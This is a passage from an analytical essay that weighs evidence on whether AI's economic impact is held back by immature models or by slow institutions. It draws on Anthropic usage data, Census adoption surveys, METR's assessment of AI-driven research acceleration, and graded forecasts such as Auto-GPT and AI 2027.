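Something like this may be happening at Anthropic. The March 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, matched conversations to the jobs in which people normally do the same tasks (Anthropic, 2026). The average wage for those tasks fell from $49.30 an hour in November 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026. Casual questions about sport and the weather had become more common, and some programming had moved to another product. The ten most common tasks also fell from 24% of conversations to 19%, but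 almost all the tasks had appeared in earlier samples, so people were spreading their use over more of the known tasks rather than finding many new ones. Three months is a short time, though, and Anthropic had released new models in the meantime.

Most customers soon move to newer models, but anyone can download an open-weight model for free and keep using it for as long as they like. Researchers could use one for the ideal test, though they would need users willing to go without anything better for years. Those users would be unusual, so in practice researchers have to rely on substitutes for the test.

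### Weaker models, experienced users and better tools

One indirect test is whether people keep using a weaker model when a stronger one is available. In February 2026, paying users of Claude's chat service could choose any of its models, and they used Opus, the strongest class, for 51% of conversations. Opus's share rose by 1.5 percentage points for each extra $10 an hour that a human worker would earn for the task, and by 2.8 points among developers, who pay for the text they process. Weaker models seem to be good enough for a lot of work, as the too-early explanation requires, but people want more competence for valuable tasks. The weaker models were not necessarily old, and some people may not have changed the default setting.

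A second substitute is to compare experienced and new users of the same model. In the March report, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. The gap was about 3 points within the same narrow kinds of task, and about 4 points after Anthropic also controlled for model, purpose and country. Mertens and colleagues measured a rise in frontier models' success rate equivalent to about 4 points every six months. Six months or more of practice may therefore raise success by roughly as much as six months of model improvement, although the two measures of success are quite different (in the March report, Claude itself judged the conversations).

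Experienced users may also succeed more often without having learned anything. Suppose half of all new users succeed 60% of the time and the other half 40% of the time, and nobody ever improves. If half of the second group give up within six months, the remaining users succeed about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for newcomers. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, and also that early adopters may have been more skilled from the start. Recording each user's success from the first week, including users who later leave, would address both problems.

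The third substitute is a better tool around an unchanged model. In the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided on its own, on a scale from 1 to 5, in its chat products and in Claude Code, which can carry out long tasks by itself. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, and still 0.26 points higher when both ran on Sonnet, a mid-range model. Writing a blog post typically took 13 rounds of discussion in the chat products and a single instruction in Claude Code. The product evidently changes how much people delegate to the same model, though people who choose Claude Code may be keener to delegate in the first place. A post written from one instruction also isn't necessarily better or more profitable.

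Anthropic's staff are a useful group to follow, since they have reorganised more than almost anyone. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. By August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Just reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person.

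These results show that gains can continue after a firm adopts AI, but Anthropic's models were improving during the same period. The shortage of attention is also hard to classify. Better ways of monitoring agents would relieve it without a new model, as the too-early explanation predicts, but an agent reliable enough that nobody had to read its work would relieve it too.

In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it implies that disappointed customers should reorganise rather than switch supplier. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, made this argument openly when she called failed attempts to introduce agents in 2025 "a failure of approach", according to VentureBeat.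 A customer could test this by repeating a failed trial with the same 2025 model and the new approach. If the trial succeeded only with a 2026 model, the approach was not the main problem.

### How far has AI spread through firms?

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) shows that the share reporting AI use to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, which immediately raised the figure. On the new question, the share grew from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, half of all businesses would be using AI by around late 2029.

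Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October, compared with 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50. The lines on his chart rise steadily, with no obvious jump when a better model came out. But each point averages six surveys, which would blur a jump, and a firm counts as a user however much or little it uses AI.

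Other measures give much higher rates because they count different things. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the Census Bureau's estimate that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025 with a survey in which about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Part of the gap exists because large firms employ so many people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. Some workers probably also use AI without their employers knowing. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cites a rate of 55.9% for September, but this is the share of business customers of Ramp, a payments company, that pay for AI.

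The depth of use matters more than these totals for the too-early explanation. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, and more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Even if AI doubled what they achieved in those hours, they would get less than 4% more done in a 40-hour week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

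The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. This forecast fits the too-early explanation, though the gain is small for a technology that is supposed to be ready. Businesses' forecasts have a mixed record. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared the share of businesses expecting to use AI with the share using it six months later. In 2023, businesses expected the share to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. By late 2025, their forecasts were about right. However, businesses can more easily predict whether they will use a product than whether it will be profitable, and early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

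The Census Bureau has also asked firms twice, two years apart, how AI affected their total employment in the previous six months. Tabarrok notes that about 95% reported no change both times. This is weak evidence against growing impact, because AI can make a firm much more productive without changing the size of its staff. The answers are also noisy. In the first round, about 5% of firms used AI but 5.4% reported an effect on employment, so some firms apparently reported an effect without using AI.

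### Why national productivity says little

American output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average growth of 2.0% a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2025, according to The Productivity Institute.

AI could be useful even if national productivity growth looks normal. National output per hour would rise by 1% if AI made people 20% more productive during 5% of working hours, or 2% more productive during half of them. Spread over three years, either gain would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth.

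Nobody could pick out an effect of that size in the productivity figures. The Bureau first estimated that productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025 and later cut this to 1.8%, Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reports. Growth also varies widely between quarters. It was 3.6% at an annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, Newsroom America reports, and 4.9% a year earlier, so looking only at those quarters might suggest a boom that the yearly figures don't show. Recessions, other investment and changes in who is working all affect the total as well. If firms are reorganising, the J-curve would also hold down the official figure while future gains were building up.

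A very large effect would still be easy to see in the national figures. If AI were already doing a fifth of the country's work at little cost, output per human hour would be about 25% higher. The figures therefore rule out a large impact today, but all three explanations already accept that there isn't one, so the figures don't rule out any of them.

### Slow institutions or unreliable models?

Some uses of AI don't have to wait for institutions to change. ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release in November 2022, and about 100 million within roughly two months. People could try it for free, without anyone's permission, and discard a bad answer. If institutions were the only obstacle to AI's power, it would have large effects wherever people can act alone. Self-employed programmers, writers and traders, who have no managers to persuade and few systems to connect, would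 be far ahead of comparable people in large firms. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that even self-employed people have clients and habits, and that starting to use a tool is much quicker than learning to work differently.

Where failures do serious harm, justified caution can look like institutional slowness. A hospital may hold back from using AI because its committees are slow, or because a model that is right 98% of the time would harm too many patients. Adoption figures for whole industries don't help much in telling these reasons apart. Kent Applied's chart shows that 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early October 2026, above the average for all businesses. But many of them may use it for letters and billing, where mistakes do little harm, and not for prescribing drugs.

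It is more useful to compare tasks, because some need a lot of reorganisation but carry little risk, and others the reverse.

| Kind of work | If unreliability causes the delay | If slow institutions cause the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap mistakes, little reorganisation (suggesting slogans) | Fast adoption | Fast adoption |
| Cheap mistakes, much reorganisation (sorting old files from ten departments) | Fast adoption | Slow adoption |
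| Costly mistakes, little reorganisation (a self-employed translator's medicine leaflets) | Slow adoption until a better model arrives | Fast adoption |
| Costly mistakes, much reorganisation (prescribing drugs in a hospital) | Slow adoption | Slow adoption |

Only the two middle rows can separate the explanations. Most of the public argument is about hospitals, courts and cars, which belong in the last row.

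Researchers could also measure reliability directly by running a current model on a firm's past cases and comparing its success rate with the break-even rate for that work. If the model is clearly above break-even and the firm still doesn't use it, slow adoption is the better explanation. If it is below, the firm is right to wait. Insurance could also provide evidence. An insurer that had examined the model's record and would cover its mistakes for a low premium would be risking its own money on the model being reliable enough. Firms that still held back would need some reason other than unreliability.

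An experiment could randomly assign similar firms to four groups. One would keep its old model and way of working, one would get only a better model, one would get only help with reorganising, and one would get both. If help with reorganising produced most of the gain even with the old model, and the gain kept growing for a year or two, that would be strong evidence for the too-early explanation. If the help benefited only firms that also had the better model, reliability would have been the obstacle.

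The cause of a delay can also change over time. Unreliable software held back self-driving cars for years, but in some places public resistance and regulation now hold them back, and better software would make little difference there.

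## Is AI's speed-up of AI research a multiplier or a self-sustaining process?

The companies that build AI are among its heaviest users. Their researchers get new models before the public does, know how they work, and need permission from few outsiders to change their own working methods. The too-early explanation is therefore weaker here than in a hospital or a bank. AI research also differs from work such as accounting because a model that helps with it may help produce a better model, which can then help with the next one.

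*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. That is much more likely if each improvement speeds up the next than if AI only makes research a few times faster.

### When progress sustains itself

*Software efficiency* is the amount of useful work a given set of chips can do, and it rises as researchers find better algorithms and training methods. Progress meets the *feedback condition* if each doubling of cumulative research effort (all research so far, by people or AI) more than doubles software efficiency.

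Let *r* be the number of doublings of efficiency that one doubling of cumulative effort yields, and suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much research per month. But each doubling also requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the next three take the following times.

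| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of effort (*r*) | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 6 months |

In the last row, all the doublings together take less than five years, no matter how many there are. Real progress would hit some physical limit at some point, but a great deal could happen before then.

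This threshold describes the whole research process, including how hard the remaining ideas are to find, rather than any one model. A model could be better than every human researcher while *r* is 0.7. Research would then go faster than ever, but each doubling would still take longer than the one before. *r* could also be 1.5 today with little visible effect, because people still supply much of the effort and companies can't double their staff every time software improves. Progress can also stay fast below the threshold, as long as companies keep buying more chips.

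### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, which took no payment, assigned the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees, who spent just over eleven weeks inside Anthropic and finished in late October. They interviewed about fifteen of its staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

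METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

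METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace went from 1 to 2, AI alone would have taken it to about 1.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought things other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the missing parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

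The 80% matters a great deal, but there is a decent rival explanation for it. In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist points out that scores for the best models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when theirs sped up by about the same amount. Perhaps Anthropic just got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Epoch AI's own analysis fits this reading, since separate straight lines for reasoning and other models described progress best.

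The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. A model can speed up research only after researchers have it, and their work then takes months to reach another model. The effect of agents that became good in late 2025 should therefore appear in 2026 scores, not in an acceleration that started in October 2025. METR's claim could still be true, because it concerns the *current* pace. But that would mean something else started the acceleration and AI then replaced it as the cause without much change in the slope, which is a little hard to believe without evidence.

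Model size may explain part of the change too. Redrawing METR's graph, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also matches the data well. With public models only, one could even argue for a jump and no change of slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. (Mowshowitz blogs as TheZvi, and RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

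Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Anthropic's safety policy treats a factor of two as a dramatic acceleration, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning line. The uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 is too wide to establish whether the speed-up is above or below two.

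### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, and gets there in three steps.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that in a normal year two thirds of progress comes from algorithms and one third from more computing. For total progress to double while computing grows as before, algorithms must supply five thirds of a normal year's progress, 2.5 times their usual contribution. If algorithms normally supply half of progress, they must contribute 3 times as much as usual. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

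Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of the computing power used for experiments. If that computing power stays the same, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step accounts for diminishing returns, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and holding the new pace then takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates that after several months it would take about 10 times as much labour, but calls this very uncertain.

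Changing one assumption changes the result a lot. The table omits the last step and starts from a case where algorithms supply two thirds of normal progress.

| What changes | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| Algorithms supply half of normal progress | 3 times | 9 times |
| AI caused 80% of the acceleration | 2.2 times | 4.8 times |
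| Overall progress is 1.4 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Overall progress is 3 times as fast | 4 times | 16 times |
| Labour matters twice as much as experiments | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| Experiments matter twice as much as labour | 2.5 times | 16 times |

The public evidence is compatible with an AI contribution worth from about two and a half to sixteen times the old research labour. That range is wide, but the direction of Cotra's argument holds in every row.

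The same formula, run forwards, shows that a large multiplier on labour produces a much smaller multiplier on overall progress. Doubling labour makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, a tenfold increase makes it 2.4 times as fast, and a hundredfold increase makes it seven times as fast. Observing only the researchers would therefore suggest a much larger change than observing only the models, which would improve moderately faster.

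Cotra uses "tenfold uplift" to mean that one researcher gets ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This is a gain in speed rather than in copies. Ten researchers in place of one would usually be a smaller gain, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to the calculated figure. This only weakly supports the calculation, because METR's first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge such gains.

 

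An earlier staff survey put the gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* made a similar complaint about that survey, asking Anthropic to define exactly what the number measured and suggesting that a third party do the interviews.

The amount of code merged gives another estimate of the speed-up. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it did between 2021 and 2024, and Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. The inference holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old code, and in the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, eight times as many lines of code came with only 30% more releases.

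Because of diminishing returns, a fixed multiplier on research effort produces a burst of progress that fades back to the old pace. Suppose cumulative research effort used to double every year, and AI then permanently makes each year's effort ten times what it would have been. Cumulative effort doubles about 3.5 times in the first year, 1.5 times in the second, 1.2 in the third and 1.1 in the fourth. If Anthropic has really kept up twice its old pace for a year because of AI, then AI's contribution must have grown throughout that year. That growth still falls short of the feedback condition, because some of it came from running more agents on more chips.

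### Agents and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about its own researchers than any other company. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that until June, agents worked fewer hours in total than OpenAI's researchers did. By mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Adoption was far from instant even at OpenAI, and *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson) found no sign of it levelling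 off. By November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the heaviest users' bills at up to $23,000 a day.

If an agent did as much in a day as a researcher, labour at OpenAI would have been 4.1 times as large in August, and Cotra's formula would imply progress about 1.7 times as fast. But an agent's hours include time spent retrying failed steps and watching training runs, and Popular AI rightly objects to treating running time as productivity. High-level planning made up only a small part of what agents produced, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI's records therefore did not yet show AI doing the work of team leaders, which Narayanan told Cotra would change his mind.

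The number of experiments is closer to a result. Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot, which alone would allow more experiments. OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), sorts its measures into inputs such as agent use, the research process, and outputs such as code, experiments and scores on a capability index. Of these, only the capability index directly measures competence. Researchers can produce more code and run more experiments for months without getting a better model. Similarly, agents can finish nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they receive while humans still set the overall direction of research.

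### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called *pretraining*. *Perplexity* is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss. In November OpenAI published this measure for 13 models, tested on some of its own code that it had kept out of training.

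Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The annual improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%. Under standard scaling laws, the decline in loss should slow, because each further reduction normally takes more computing than the last.

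This looks much more like a turning point than anything in the Anthropic data, but it may have little to do with AI doing research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, with plenty of computing power available. The earlier figures support this. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pretraining hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A ratio of seven is easier to reach when the starting pace is close to zero. Mowshowitz also mentions Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of test code is small.

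Loss also leaves out everything that a model learns after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point and publishes Anthropic's loss curve. Conversely, in 2026 OpenAI's loss broke its trend but broader capability indexes did not. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer.

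Gw's account and the AI-driven one predict different things for 2027. On gw's account, the loss should soon go back to falling slowly, because a backlog of research can only be used up once. If agents are finding the improvements, the loss should keep falling fast even with no backlog left.

### Will experiments become the bottleneck?

The researcher Ege Erdil has long argued that AI progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on ideas. Research staff and computing power have grown together, so we can't tell from the historical record whether staff alone would have achieved much. On this view, a company that ran brilliant AI researchers on all its chips would mostly end up with more experiments waiting for computing power.

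In Cotra's square-root formula, labour can make up for missing experiments without limit. A stricter formula takes the harmonic mean of labour and experiment computing. Under that formula, ten times the labour makes algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of labour can double their rate of improvement. If algorithms supply two thirds of normal progress, the overall pace can't exceed 1.67 times the old one. METR's central estimate of 2 would contradict such a tight bottleneck, but its figure of 1.4 for all developers would be consistent with it and would require only four times the labour. The disagreement with Erdil therefore depends partly on which of METR's estimates one accepts.

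Bottlenecks also make the feedback condition harder to meet. If labour and experiments matter equally and only the labour grows as software improves, *r* has to exceed 2 instead of 1. The usual reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them, which brings the requirement back to 1. That works for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but not for ideas that they can evaluate only in a full-sized training run.

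Such runs take time as well as chips. Gw cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest ones. Suppose a new generation of models takes eight months of research and a four-month run. Researchers who work ten times as fast would cut the total from twelve months to 4.8, and infinitely fast ones would cut it to four, so faster research alone can speed up the process at most threefold. A company could choose shorter runs, or improve a model after pretraining while the next run is still going, but it would have to give something up or use more chips.

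Choosing better experiments is the most promising way around this. Suppose an AI picked experiments so well that researchers learned as much from each one as they now learn from two. Under Cotra's formula, doubling progress would then take 3.1 times as much labour, rather than 6.3 times.

An AI with good research judgement would therefore loosen the constraint that Erdil expects to bind. These gains would have a limit, though, because nobody can answer a question that needs a full experiment by running only part of it.

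Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct reply to Erdil, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind it. OpenAI, which has no reason to play down its own progress, expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than the growth in code and experiments.

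In Asterisk, Narayanan and Cotra discussed how AI's need to learn from failures in real use limits the speed of its progress. Software efficiency could double many times in the laboratory without supplying that experience. AI research might then sustain itself on well-specified tasks, the kind METR measured, while AI's competence at many other jobs rose much more slowly.

### What the next readings would mean

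On METR's graph, dprkay uses a current trend of about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15 points a year. The table gives invented scores for the next two years, assuming spending on chips and staff grows as it did before.

| Points gained in the year to October | Steady multiplier | Fading multiplier | Self-sustaining growth |
|---|---|---|---|
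| 2026 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 2027 | 29 | 21 | 42 |
| 2028 | 29 | 17 | 65 |

A fixed uplift to labour would produce the pattern in the middle column. The same pattern would appear if Anthropic's acceleration came from a late start with reinforcement learning and the gains from it were running out. In the first column, AI's help grows just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

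Rising numbers would not be enough to show that growth is self-sustaining, because companies are rapidly buying chips and higher spending could produce the same curve. The index's questions may also become too easy, which would make real acceleration look like a slowdown, and each point on the index may not represent the same amount of progress.

A better measure is the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. If that amount halves in twelve months, then nine, then seven, while the company's computing budget for research stays flat, the feedback condition holds. If the halvings speed up only when the budget grows, chips are driving progress and AI multiplies what they can do.

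A company could also test AI's contribution directly. It would give two research groups equal staff and computing power, but let one use its newest agents and restrict the other to agents a year older. After six months, it would compare how much each group had improved a small model. Repeating the test every year would show whether the advantage of newer agents was growing. If the group with newer agents ran far more experiments but found no more improvements than the other, that would be strong evidence for Erdil's view.

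## How have predictions of rapid impact from cheap, fast models fared?

Several well-known predictions about AI's impact have now reached their deadlines. To score one fairly, we need its date, exact wording, any conditions, deadline and outcome. We also need to know which explanation it relied on, because otherwise a failed prediction can't help us choose between the explanations.

People judging a prediction can easily overlook its conditions. Suppose someone says in 2024 that once a model can do an accountant's job, a thousand copies will replace a large accounting firm within a year. If no model can do the job by 2026, the claim is still untested. It fails only if such a model has existed for a year and its copies haven't replaced the firm. Hedges are also easy to overlook. Someone who says events "may" happen, and means a 30% chance for each, expects about 70% of them not to happen.

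### Estimates that assumed able models

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how many copies of a human-level AI its developer could run. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, assumes that such an AI arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and needs 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. Training would then take as many operations as running one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. The computers that trained the model could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

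The same division can be done for a weak model. Steinhardt (2023), in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, calculated that the computing power used to train GPT-3 could run it for about 3,400 years at the speed of human thought. OpenAI could have run 3,400 copies for a year when GPT-3 came out in 2020, but they could have done little useful work. Karnofsky was asking what happens when each copy is as able as a person, so this is no evidence against him.

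Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also projected what a typical language model would be like in 2030. It would think about five times as fast as people, and its developer could run enough copies to do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. That projection depends on what each copy can do, which Steinhardt also forecast, so it can be proved wrong. Steinhardt expected the model to be better than most professional mathematicians at proving well-posed theorems by 2030, a level AI reached about four years early. Steinhardt expected autonomy to be the main bottleneck, with models working for the equivalent of several human days before someone had to reset or correct them.

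### Auto-GPT

In March 2023, the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, a free program that was an early attempt to get more out of a model by letting it run alone. After the user gave it a goal, GPT-4 listed steps, carried out the first by searching the web or saving a file, and used each result to choose the next step. Within weeks, more than 100,000 people had bookmarked the program on GitHub. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called such programs the next frontier in prompting models.

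Most enthusiasts gave no deadline, so their predictions can't be marked right or wrong. Much of the excitement rested on the assumption that GPT-4 was already good enough and only needed a loop to keep it working, which is a version of the too-early explanation. But Auto-GPT, which ran GPT-4 in such a loop, often repeated itself or lost track of its goal.

GPT-4's task horizon shows why. METR later estimated that GPT-4 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person 3.5 minutes. If its failure rate were constant throughout a task, it would complete a one-hour task about once in 140,000 attempts. If its success rate instead fell with task length as gradually as GPT-5's does, it would do so about once in a hundred. GPT-4 also wasn't cheap, at 3 cents for every thousand tokens (pieces of words) it read and 6 cents for every thousand it wrote. A step that read 6,400 tokens and wrote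 1,600 cost 29 cents, so an attempt with fifty such steps cost more than $14 and would usually fail.

Coding agents such as Claude Code also put a model in a loop and let it choose its next step, and by September 2025 Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year. The idea behind Auto-GPT was therefore sound, but it needed a better model. This is one of the clearest cases for the threshold explanation, since working without stopping hardly helped GPT-4 but helped its successors a great deal. But the newer agents also have much better tools. Someone could measure how much the tools contributed by running a model from late 2026 inside the original Auto-GPT.

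### Altman on agents and Amodei on code

In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) quotes his words "we may see", but also reports that he predicted agents *will* join the workforce. Expectations were high enough that, according to Fortune (2025), some fans had taken OpenAI employees' teasers as a sign that the company already had AGI.

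AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Altman's forecast as missed. That is a little harsh, since programmers were already giving agents substantial work in 2025, so agents had joined one part of the workforce. The claim about companies' output was much further off, as most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect on productivity. Altman's forecast relied on agents becoming good enough and companies putting them to use within months, and both came close to happening only in software.

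Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more definite forecast. In March 2025 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within 12 months, according to Fortune (2025). If he meant all the world's code, the 90% forecast missed its September deadline by a wide margin. In April 2025, Satya Nadella had put the share at Microsoft, one of the keenest adopters, at 20% to 30%. In October Amodei said that the 90% figure had come true inside Anthropic and some of its customers. If so, the forecast was roughly a month late for the group of programmers most favourable to it.

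Even if Amodei's forecast had come true, it would not have shown rapid impact, because a model can write nearly all the code at a company that ships only slightly more software. Amodei expected programmers to keep deciding what the software should do, and in the GitHub study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, releases grew far less than code did.

Amodei later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, though he wouldn't necessarily have predicted how far ahead code would get. That margin is large, because task horizons grow a hundredfold in two years at METR's latest rate.

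### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month scenario that runs from clumsy personal assistants to superintelligence. It is the forecast that makes most use of digital advantages. In March 2027 a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coding model, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. The copies make algorithms improve only about four times as fast, because experiments and diminishing returns limit the gains. The scenario therefore combines a threshold, the point at which models outclass human programmers, with a fairly weak multiplier after it.

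The title of AI 2027 caused some confusion. The forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, every other year less, and the years after 2027 a combined 60%. That person would consider 2027 the most likely single year but still think AGI will probably come later.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so the end of 2025 resembled late September in the AI 2027 scenario. The largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The scenario's descriptions were also largely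 accurate, including personal assistants that few people used and coding agents that started to change programmers' work out of public view.

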